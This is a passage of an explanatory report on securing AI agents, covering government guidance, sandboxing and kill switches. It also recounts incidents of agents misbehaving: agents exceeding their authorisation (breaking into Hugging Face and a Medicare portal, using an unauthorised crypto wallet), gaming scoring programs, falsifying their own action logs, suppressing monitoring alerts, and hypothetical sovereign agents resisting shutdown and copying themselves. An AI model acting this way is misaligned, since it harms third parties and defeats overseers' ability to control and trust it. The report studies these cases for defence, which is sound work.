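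The two statements are compatible if agents do only minor jobs in important places. An agent at a water company could sort maintenance reports without being able to control the pumps. But "mission-critical" suggests something more serious than sorting reports, and the agencies give no examples.

It seems more likely that the agencies know many organisations have already gone beyond their advice. Some of their other recommendations make sense only for riskier uses. For example, they suggest keeping "high-risk agents" in separate parts of a network and requiring both a human and several agents to agree to high-stakes actions. These safeguards don't withdraw the advice against riskier uses, but a manager who wants to use agents for sensitive work can read them as permission.

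The advice is also hard to apply because the risk depends on the agent's access as well as its task. The support agent the agencies describe became a route to customers' accounts and refunds, even though sorting complaints sounds harmless. The agencies do not define "low-risk", but they recommend classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether the organisation could reverse it. This is more useful than judging a whole job by its description.

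In May, the NCSC set a stricter test in its summary of the guidance, writing that an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). Taken literally, this would rule out many agents, since the six agencies themselves describe agents' decisions as opaque and warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. Containment is the most achievable of the three, because an organisation can limit what an agent can access without understanding how it makes decisions.

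The agencies also raise the option of abolishing a task instead of automating it, which receives little attention in the debate about agents. If a purchase passes through four approvals and three of them never change anything, the organisation can drop those three. That saves more time than automating them and creates no new way in for an attacker.

### Later advice from Australia and Britain

On 24 July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to begin with "lower-risk use cases before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". Low-risk work is a starting point in this advice, whereas the strictest sentence in the May guidance makes it a limit. Only the emphasis has changed, since the May guidance also recommends deploying agents in stages. The directorate again asked for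 clear approval points before high-risk actions, and for ways to review an agent's actions and reverse them where necessary.

The NCSC followed on 20 August with interim advice, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). The NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) sets out the NCSC's three levels of human involvement. People can approve each action before it happens, watch and intervene, or leave the agent to work without review. The NCSC recommends keeping people involved in higher-risk uses, with named individuals or groups responsible for what the agent does.

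Much of the August advice concerns sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no outside connection and uses a model running on the organisation's own machines. An agent at the most restricted level can still misread a document, but it can't send the contents to an outsider. It also can't answer a supplier's email, so this level suits analysis far better than purchasing.

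The NCSC warns that an agent may find and exploit flaws in its sandbox. OpenAI's models did this in July, when they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. The NCSC therefore advises using several layers of isolation and checking each one regularly.

The practical advice includes running early trials during office hours, when staff are there to watch, and allowing work at night or weekends after the organisation's controls have proved effective. Long tasks need particular care, because an agent may lose an important instruction when the system shortens its record of earlier steps. Separate software can add a password to an agent's outgoing request, so that the agent never holds the password and cannot leak it.

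The NCSC also wants every organisation to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Closing the agent's program may not be enough, so staff should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the underlying model. They should rehearse shutting the agent off, because a company that uses an agent for purchasing needs another way to buy things once it is off.

### Why the agencies want agents of their own

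Some of the same agencies plan to use agents where they advise the most caution. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in a lecture this year that the agency would "hardwire" agents into cyber defence at machine speed, The Record reported. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* gives a target of five years and lists energy, water, health care, transport and finance among the sectors the agents would protect.

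Under the NCSC's Cyber Shield plan, "red" agents would look for weaknesses in a network while "blue" agents defended it. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*, the blueprint includes "autonomous remediation", which means fixing problems without waiting for a person.

The agencies justify this mainly by the speed and number of attacks. Keast-Butler noted that software flaws are being discovered faster. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC wants agents to find and deal with flaws "beyond human scale". The Australian Signals Directorate wrote in July that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier" for defenders. The fast attacks of the autumn strengthened this argument.

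Cyber Shield does not strictly contradict the May guidance, because the NCSC has set conditions for it. The AI must be reliable and explainable enough to use with confidence on working systems, and each organisation would control the agents on its own network. The guidance says its cautions apply until security practices, tests and standards mature, so a government can reasonably develop the technology for 2031 while telling companies not to rely on it in 2026.

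A defensive agent would be an unusually attractive target for hijackers. To repair a power company's network, a blue agent needs permission to change important systems, which is the kind of broad access the agencies warn against. It also has to examine suspicious emails, files and network traffic, much of which attackers have written, so it would be constantly exposed to prompt injection. A hijacked red agent would be almost as bad, since it would already have a list of the network's weaknesses.

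Agents that only detect attacks avoid much of this danger because they need to read systems but not change them. An attacker might still manipulate such an agent into ignoring a break-in, but could not use it to switch off the electricity. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC recommend uses for defenders including detecting attacks and strengthening systems beforehand.

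Agents may write fixes faster, but they cannot remove an organisation's practical reasons for delaying those fixes. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, David Chismon quotes a maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

### Whether ordinary cyber security is enough

The six agencies want organisations to secure AI as part of their existing cyber security work. They argue that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems", which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other systems. A separate AI security team might also miss attacks that begin in an old part of the network and end in an agent.

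The purchasing example supports them. Banks and large companies used limited permissions, separate accounts, approvals and backups long before AI agents existed, and together these measures would have stopped the theft or greatly reduced it. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) highlighted the NCSC's finding that the autumn's attacks exploited no new weaknesses. That finding concerns attackers' own agents, so it is of little use in judging whether someone could hijack an organisation's agent.

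Yet the agencies concede that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents". They do not list which ones fail, but other parts of the guidance suggest several. Security software often looks for unusual behaviour, so it can miss a hijacked agent that does harm through actions that look normal. Managers assume that an employee who handled a case properly once will do so again, but an agent given identical instructions may act differently the next time. An agent may also create other agents to do part of its work, sometimes without its operators' knowledge.

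Other controls depend on qualities that an agent lacks. An employee who gets a strange order from an unknown caller may become suspicious, ask a colleague or worry about being sacked. The NCSC reminded organisations in August that an agent "does not have common sense". A written policy that relies on staff to notice anything odd will therefore protect an agent much less than it protects a person.

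Requiring two people to approve a large payment works because a fraudster has to deceive two people who think separately. The agencies suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions of moderate importance, but two agents built on the same model may both follow the same hidden instruction in an invoice. The second approval gives much more protection if it comes from a person, or from a simple program that compares the bank details with an earlier record.

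Experience with older systems can mislead. David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection because many web security specialists had assumed that they were the same problem and would have the same kind of fix. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had built databases into their services without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies now add language models to most of their software in the same way.

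The agencies are right that the people who manage a company's accounts, networks and backups should restrict its agents, since they are best placed to do it. The methods these staff already use work well on agents when they limit what an agent can reach, because those limits hold even if the agent has been fooled. Methods that depend on the account holder's good judgement need replacing.

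## Agents that break rules without being told to

An agent can misuse its access even when no outsider has tampered with it and its owner has asked for nothing harmful. In unprompted rule-breaking, the agent pursues an acceptable task by doing something harmful that the person who set the task did not authorise and would not have wanted. AI researchers call this "misalignment" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), though they also use the word for models that fail to follow instructions.

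### How it differs from bugs, hijacking and loss of control

A booking program that puts two people in one seat has an ordinary software error. It will usually make the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise, and a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. When an AI agent breaks a rule, there may be no faulty line, because the model picks an action that looks likely to complete the task and the software around it carries it out correctly. The task often succeeds, so nobody sees an error message.

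When an agent breaks a rule, investigators can look for an email or web page that carried an outsider's instruction. If they find only the owner's reasonable request, the cause lies in the model or in the wording of the goal.

Rule-breaking differs from loss of control because people can normally still stop the agent. But they have to notice the violation first, and in several of the cases below nobody did for weeks or months.

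### How training on a score can produce it

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a scoring program marks each attempt using only the criteria its designers thought to include. Training then adjusts the model to make the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely.

The agent in the Five Eyes guidance that disables security updates to avoid restarts could have learned to do so during training. Suppose a developer trains it on a simulated server for 100 hours and awards a point for every hour the server is running. If the agent installs the updates, it loses an hour to restarts and scores 99, whereas switching them off earns it 100. Training will therefore favour switching off the updates, even though nobody told the agent to leave the server unprotected. Deducting ten points for a missed update would reverse the result,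 provided that the developer thought of the penalty and the scoring program could detect missed updates.

Even when training has no faults, an owner can cause the same problem by giving the agent a goal based only on running time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may take extreme actions to reach a goal when nobody enforces clear limits. The owner can fix a badly worded goal by rewording it, but this may not help if the model learned in training to take shortcuts, because it may then take them in tasks its developer never tested.

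OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, found signs of such learning in its own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. The agent got hold of the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Attempts at complex cheating became more common over one training run, and the training reinforced them. Forlini quotes a related argument that Yoshua Bengio made in September. He said that if the scoring program misses the cheating, it rewards the attempt, and similar cheating becomes more likely.

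### The gym-booking agent

In a notice of 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described an AI assistant that had altered an Australian gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

The case fits the definition well, and ASD cited it as an example of specification gaming. The user's goal, a place in a class, was harmless, and no outsider interfered. The harm was minor, but it fell on a stranger who had not chosen to deal with an AI agent. The gym's system must also have had a weakness, since one customer should not be able to remove another. A dishonest member could perhaps have exploited it by hand, but most people who want a gym class would never look for it.

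ASD extended its low-risk rule to individuals and told them to approve their agents' actions, particularly when other people or outside services are involved. It advised organisations that run online services to scan their software for weaknesses, check users' identities properly, and expect agents to find and exploit flaws quickly. The advice to organisations may do more good, because a gym cannot control which assistants its members use, and booking a class sounds like the kind of low-risk task that ASD allows.

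### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that it bypassed the portal's access controls to get them.

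The breach belongs in this category if nobody asked the agent to obtain restricted files. OpenAI has published a similar case that suggests how this can happen. An internal model working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website, which OpenAI did not name. The site blocked the first request, but the model found a way around the block. The model wrote out its reasoning as it worked, and in it repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical before going ahead.

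That detail makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. The gym's assistant may never have detected that it was treating another customer unfairly, but the agent on the government website had been refused and had written about the ethics of getting round the refusal. An automated grader then marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging the break-in. If a grader gives good marks to such behaviour during training, the model can learn to repeat it.

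### OpenAI's list of incidents

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI began publishing reports of such behaviour under a new disclosure framework in September, starting with six incidents. By 16 October the list had grown to 19. The incidents dated from January to 6 October, but most occurred in May or June and came to light months later.

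In one case from June, a model needed to make a payment to complete its task and used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The model had found the wallet's details publicly available and reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the October case, a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Developers rely on such graders to catch cheating by other models, so a dishonest grader could leave bad behaviour undetected in many other tests.

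OpenAI also reported in October that AI agents working inside the company had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring. This included suppressing alerts, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

The public list is incomplete. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California's lawsuit alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but had made only 27 public. Some of the gap may come from differences in what counts as an incident. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had treated some earlier misbehaviour as a research matter, but handled the July break-in as a security breach and disclosed it publicly. OpenAI said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that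 appears in training, testing or use. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses more cases has worse models or is more honest about them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest of the 2026 cases began in July, when OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to know what its models could do, so it reduced their safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet.

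Many of the tasks were impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

On 8 July, stuck agents found a way to leave messages for others on one of OpenAI's internal systems. Three days later, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, Xinhua reports. Meanwhile, agents had gained administrator access to a group of machines on OpenAI's research network. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July.

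OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the company resumed its tests within days.

The case does not fit the definition perfectly, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack. But it had given each agent a particular program to attack and a particular way in, and that permission did not extend to other targets or methods.

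The agents also influenced one another, which makes the case look a little like hijacking. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it within six minutes to go ahead. But the messages came from agents in the same set of tests, and no outsider had planted them. Agents can therefore come up with a harmful instruction that no person gave.

### How METR investigated

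METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

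The three investigators could not read that much material in six days, so they had AI agents analyse most of it and checked what they could by hand. They found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the exchange of messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack spread quickly once it began, and of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined in.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended for the public. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. For the test, OpenAI had switched off Sol's filters against hacking requests, and METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

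### Why the agents joined the attack

METR classified the reasons that appeared in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most gave several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To reach the scoring program or learn about it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared systems or login details | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
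| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly interested in the scoring program, and about 30 were mainly interested in solutions or other attempts. METR warned that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had not had time to check the classifications in detail.

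This finding differs from the explanation that Hugging Face and OpenAI gave. According to KQED, OpenAI said the models thought Hugging Face might be storing the test answers. According to METR, many agents already knew how to produce the flag without solving the task. They had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to find out how the check worked so they could fool it.

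OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

Believing that the test was stricter led the agents to look for more elaborate ways to cheat, so stricter scoring alone may not prevent specification gaming. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of those records as experiments. Better checks still help if agents can't get round them, but developers also need to reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible.

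The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One declined to take part, another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences or without proper permission.

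No agent in the transcripts tried to alert a person, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. A company could give every agent a simple way to report trouble, though the July agents did not look for one.

### What METR's findings leave open

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also did not examine the agents' later activity on OpenAI's network, because the period under investigation ended on 13 July.

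OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR wrote that, except where it said otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motive. METR estimated that its records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, which is enough to establish the scale of the attack. The findings about motive depend on text that the agents wrote and on summaries of it by METR's AI analysis agents, which made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers too charitably. The analysis agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR could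 not rule out that they had misled the investigators.

### How governments responded

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected both to the Medicare breach and to OpenAI's delay in disclosing it, which lasted months, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). He raised his "extreme concern" with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the government ordered a forensic investigation. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese also described the breach in a speech to the United Nations, and that three other government systems may have been affected.

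The government's handling of the breach also came under scrutiny. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) notes that the Department of Home Affairs has since issued a mandatory direction to government bodies because of the incident. Such a direction can make departments protect their systems better, but it does not require a foreign AI company to report a breach sooner.

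In the United States, state law officers took the lead. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The statement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, which could suggest that the public had access to it, but OpenAI describes the main model in the attack as internal only.

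California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, which in California law means interference with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards OpenAI had produced since July.

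What OpenAI's team saw in May supports Bonta's claim that the company could have foreseen trouble, but it doesn't prove that anyone foresaw an attack on another company. Even if OpenAI's reply is true, it may be a weak defence, because a widely known danger is easier to foresee.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted misled customers instead. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and is seeking binding orders to change its practices, which could matter more than the penalties.

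Security agencies have mostly responded by issuing advice, as ASD did in July and the NCSC did in August. Britain's AISI has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing. METR cites the report as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

### Badly contained tests or warnings of something worse

The July break-in can be seen as a badly contained experiment. OpenAI took models that were good at hacking, removed some of their safeguards, gave them impossible tasks and let them run for days on shared systems, none of which ordinary users do. On this view, the remedy is better isolation and closer monitoring, and OpenAI has promised both. It has also blocked models from the live internet during training and testing.

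Others see the attack as a warning about what more capable agents will do. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", but its account supports both views, since it blames weak safeguards as well as habits the model acquired in training.

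Some cases happened in ordinary use, which suggests that bad tests don't explain all of the rule-breaking. The gym's assistant was working for a customer, and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring were doing internal work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Of these, 21 came from reports by Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so the problem is not confined to one company. The collection can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because developers choose what to publish and nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without trouble.

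Evidence about what causes this behaviour would help more than a longer list of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause. OpenAI's finding that training rewarded cheating is a partial answer. If it is right, a stronger test environment will contain the next model without making it less likely to cheat.

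Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same impossible tasks in a properly isolated environment, changing only the scoring so that agents receive credit for reporting that a task is impossible. If the cheating nearly disappeared, the design of the original test would probably be the main cause. If it continued, the models would have a more general tendency to break rules, and their developers would need to train them differently.

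The same experiment could show how far agents would go, which METR's investigation did not cover. A few agents refused to join in or limited the damage, which suggests that the models had some restraint, but it seldom changed what they did. Evidence that agents were hiding their actions from people would be more worrying, and would bear on whether such incidents could lead to a lasting loss of control. METR found many attempts to get past automated checks, but only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people.

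## Loss of control as a national security threat

Hugging Face took two days to lock out the AI agents that broke into its systems in July 2026. British intelligence chiefs warn of AI systems that people might not be able to lock out or shut down at all.

### What the term means

People have lost control of an AI system when they can no longer reliably correct, restrict or stop it, even if it has not yet done any harm. They may not notice straight away, just as a lorry driver may not discover that the brakes have failed until the first hill.

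The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with researchers at the American think tank, defines loss of control more narrowly. Under its definition, a model must have departed so far from its "authorized constraints" that its operator can no longer prevent or limit the unwanted results. A system that followed all its rules would not qualify, even if nobody could switch it off.

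People can lose control passively, by no longer supervising a system properly. According to the House of Lords Library, this may happen because some systems are fast or opaque, because people trust automated decisions too much (automation bias), or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can oversee.

Suppose a council lets an agent decide housing applications. At first, staff check every decision. After a year with few mistakes, they check one in fifty, and the people who knew the rules best retire. The council can no longer tell when the agent is wrong or do the work without it, even though the agent has not resisted anyone.

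The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026) that agents used to finish tasks quickly while people stayed meaningfully involved, but that long autonomous runs and sprawling interactions between agents are increasingly common. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) lists "gradual human disempowerment", in which more and more decisions pass to AI, among its three most pressing risks from agents.

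Active loss of control happens when an AI system itself undermines oversight. Someone might design it to do so, either to harm others or to protect the system from interference. It could also happen without anyone intending it, if a misaligned model hid information from its overseers or sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did badly in a test to conceal an ability.

Both kinds can be temporary or permanent. Only the escape from OpenAI's test in this table is a real case.

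| | People can regain control | People cannot regain control |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The council suspends its housing agent and retrains staff | A power grid depends so heavily on agents that switching them off would do more damage than leaving them on |
| Active | Agents escape from a test, and the company they attack locks them out | Copies of an agent keep running on machines that nobody can find |

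If an agent escapes for two days, one set of barriers has failed. The loss of control would be irreversible only if every later attempt to stop the agent also failed or required sacrifices people were unwilling to make. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves its highest severity level for cases in which corrective measures do not work, harm is widespread and few options for containment remain. The institute expects control to be lost gradually, which would leave more time to respond but make it harder to agree that an emergency had begun.

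### MI5's speech and the House of Lords

The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* reports on the annual threat update that Sir Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, gave on 16 October 2025. He said MI5 had spent more than a century out-innovating its human adversaries and now also had to consider whether autonomous AI systems might one day "evade human oversight and control".

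McCallum said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risks of hype and scaremongering. He ruled out Hollywood scenarios and called himself a tech optimist on the whole. He said AI might never "mean" to cause harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to do so. The risk he described therefore doesn't depend on hostile intent, which MI5 would look for first in a spy or a terrorist. He gave no example of a system that had evaded control, and he asked only that the agencies start thinking about the problem.

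Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, raised the warning in Parliament. In a question scheduled for a short debate on 8 January 2026, he asked what the government was doing to ensure that advanced AI remained "safe and controllable". He repeated McCallum's words about evading oversight but not the caveats, which the House of Lords Library quoted in its briefing for peers. Such a debate can draw out the government's position, but it ends without a vote and so cannot change the law.

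Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, had already said in a written answer in December 2025 that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told MPs that she was thinking about specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill". ControlAI, a campaign group supported by more than 100 parliamentarians, wanted much more, including a ban on developing superintelligent AI.

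### The warnings of autumn 2026

In his next update, on 13 October 2026, McCallum discussed AI both as a tool for attackers and as a risk in itself, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). His greatest concern about misuse was biological weapons, though CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that this danger had not yet materialised. MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre could in principle study both misuse and the risks from AI itself.

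Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, told the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December that AI could advance beyond humanity's ability to control it, according to *MI6 Chief Warns Humanity Could Lose Control of Artificial Intelligence* (The Intellectualist, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on Sky News. *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that she spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks". She urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and keep people involved in all key decisions.

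"Potentially catastrophic" describes how bad an outcome could be, not how likely it is. Metreweli applied the phrase to loss of control and also to chemical and biological weapons, autonomous weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

Her proposal for crisis hotlines with China is more specific and would be useful if an agent escaped. If an uncontrolled agent attacked a Chinese power company from servers in the United States, Chinese officials would need a quick way to find out whether the US government had ordered the attack, and a reason to believe the answer.

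### The argument that an AI system could be a threat actor

Security agencies use "threat actor" for a person or group that may cause harm, such as a criminal gang or a foreign hacking unit. In most of their warnings, AI is a tool that threat actors use. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, published in late October 2026, is about AI agents that could become threat actors themselves.

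In their CNAS report, Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers discuss agents that operate outside human control and "pursue open-ended, evolving survival". Hermes (2026) quotes the phrase in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI. The summary in Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) contrasts these sovereign agents with agents that go rogue during a task. A sovereign agent would have no task after which it would stop.

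The argument for taking this possibility seriously has four premises:

1. AI agents can gain the abilities they would need to operate without people.
2. Some agents will pursue aims that their operators reject.
3. Those agents could obtain money, computing power or copies of themselves.
4. People could fail to stop them in time.

If all four are true, an agent could keep doing harm after everyone responsible for it wanted it to stop. Security services would have to track its resources and cut them off, as they would with a hostile group, but they would have no leader to arrest or government to deter.

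### Whether agents can gain the abilities

In 2025 experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, according to the House of Lords Library, which cited that year's *International AI Safety Report* and its October update. The Library also quoted AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which found that "some of the capabilities" a model would need to evade control were improving. The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* still judged that systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though they were getting better at working autonomously.

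The 2025 view is now out of date, at least in its broadest form. CNAS writes that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cyber security tests. OpenAI later reported that agents inside the company had weakened its monitoring. Two models have also solved the hardest of AISI's practice networks for hacking. AI systems can therefore undermine particular controls, but no public case shows a system that could defeat all of them or evade recapture for long.

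An agent would need many abilities at once to survive outside human control. It would have to break into systems, hide, pay its bills, repair its own software and adapt when defenders changed tactics, possibly for years. Most tests measure these skills separately and over much shorter periods. An agent with a 95% chance of avoiding a serious mistake each day would have only about a one-in-five chance of avoiding one for a month.

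That calculation underestimates groups of agents, which can recover from one another's mistakes. The July agents shared their discoveries, so an agent that got stuck could use a method that another had found. Better models will also make fewer mistakes. Hayum and colleagues, again quoted by Hermes, write, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." The trend in capabilities makes it plausible that they will be possible soon, but nobody has publicly demonstrated that they already are.

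### Whether agents would pursue aims their operators reject

The rule-breaking of 2026 is good evidence for a weak version of this premise. OpenAI's agents continued their attack after writing that it was outside their task. Experiments had already produced worse behaviour. In a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, which the House of Lords Library cites, models with harmless business goals blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. The company was fictional, and the researchers had designed the situation to put the models under stress.

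But an agent that cheats to finish a task is very different from one that pursues its own survival. The July agents were mostly trying to reach or understand a scoring program, and they would have had no score to pursue once someone stopped the test.

One reply is that survival helps with almost any task, because an agent can't finish its work after someone switches it off. An agent with a very long task might therefore resist being shut down even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. This is plausible, but the effect should be weak for short tasks, and developers can train models to accept being stopped.

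A person could also give an agent the aim deliberately. A criminal might tell an agent to earn money and keep itself running, then go to prison or lose track of it. A state's hackers might lose control of an agent they had built for attacks, through sabotage or a failure that spread between agents. In these cases, someone is misusing the agent at first, and it becomes a threat actor when its operator can no longer stop it.

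The premise also requires only a few such agents. If one in a million long-running agents behaved this way, there would be ten among ten million. Developers would have to make the behaviour extremely rare, and they cannot control people who retrain an open-weight model to be harder to stop.

### Money, computing power and copies

Agents have already used resources that nobody gave them, including a cryptocurrency wallet and administrator access to some of OpenAI's machines. AISI tested models on some of the steps they would need to take to copy themselves to new computers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

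An agent might not need much money to keep itself running. If a server powerful enough to run it cost £3 an hour, each copy would need about £26,000 a year, which a modest online fraud could bring in. An agent that stole twice as much could pay for a second copy. The Center for AI Policy imagines an agent that could secretly obtain and spend millions of dollars, far more than it would need to keep running.

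The evidence is weaker than the success rates suggest. AISI noted that in a real attempt a model would have to complete several steps in a row undetected, which AISI thought models could not yet do. The largest models need specialised chips, and their parameters fill enormous files that developers have strong commercial reasons to protect. Companies that rent out computing power can also close an account when a payment turns out to be fraudulent.

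These obstacles protect the newest models best. In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino warn that most leading AI companies are vulnerable to theft by highly capable states and criminals. An agent working inside such a company might find the same weaknesses. An agent built on an open-weight model wouldn't have to steal anything, because anyone can download the parameters. Such models are only months behind the best.

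### Whether people could fail to stop them in time

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how long rule-breaking can go unnoticed. The company missed the significance of warning signs in May, and Australia's government did not learn of the June Medicare breach until months later.

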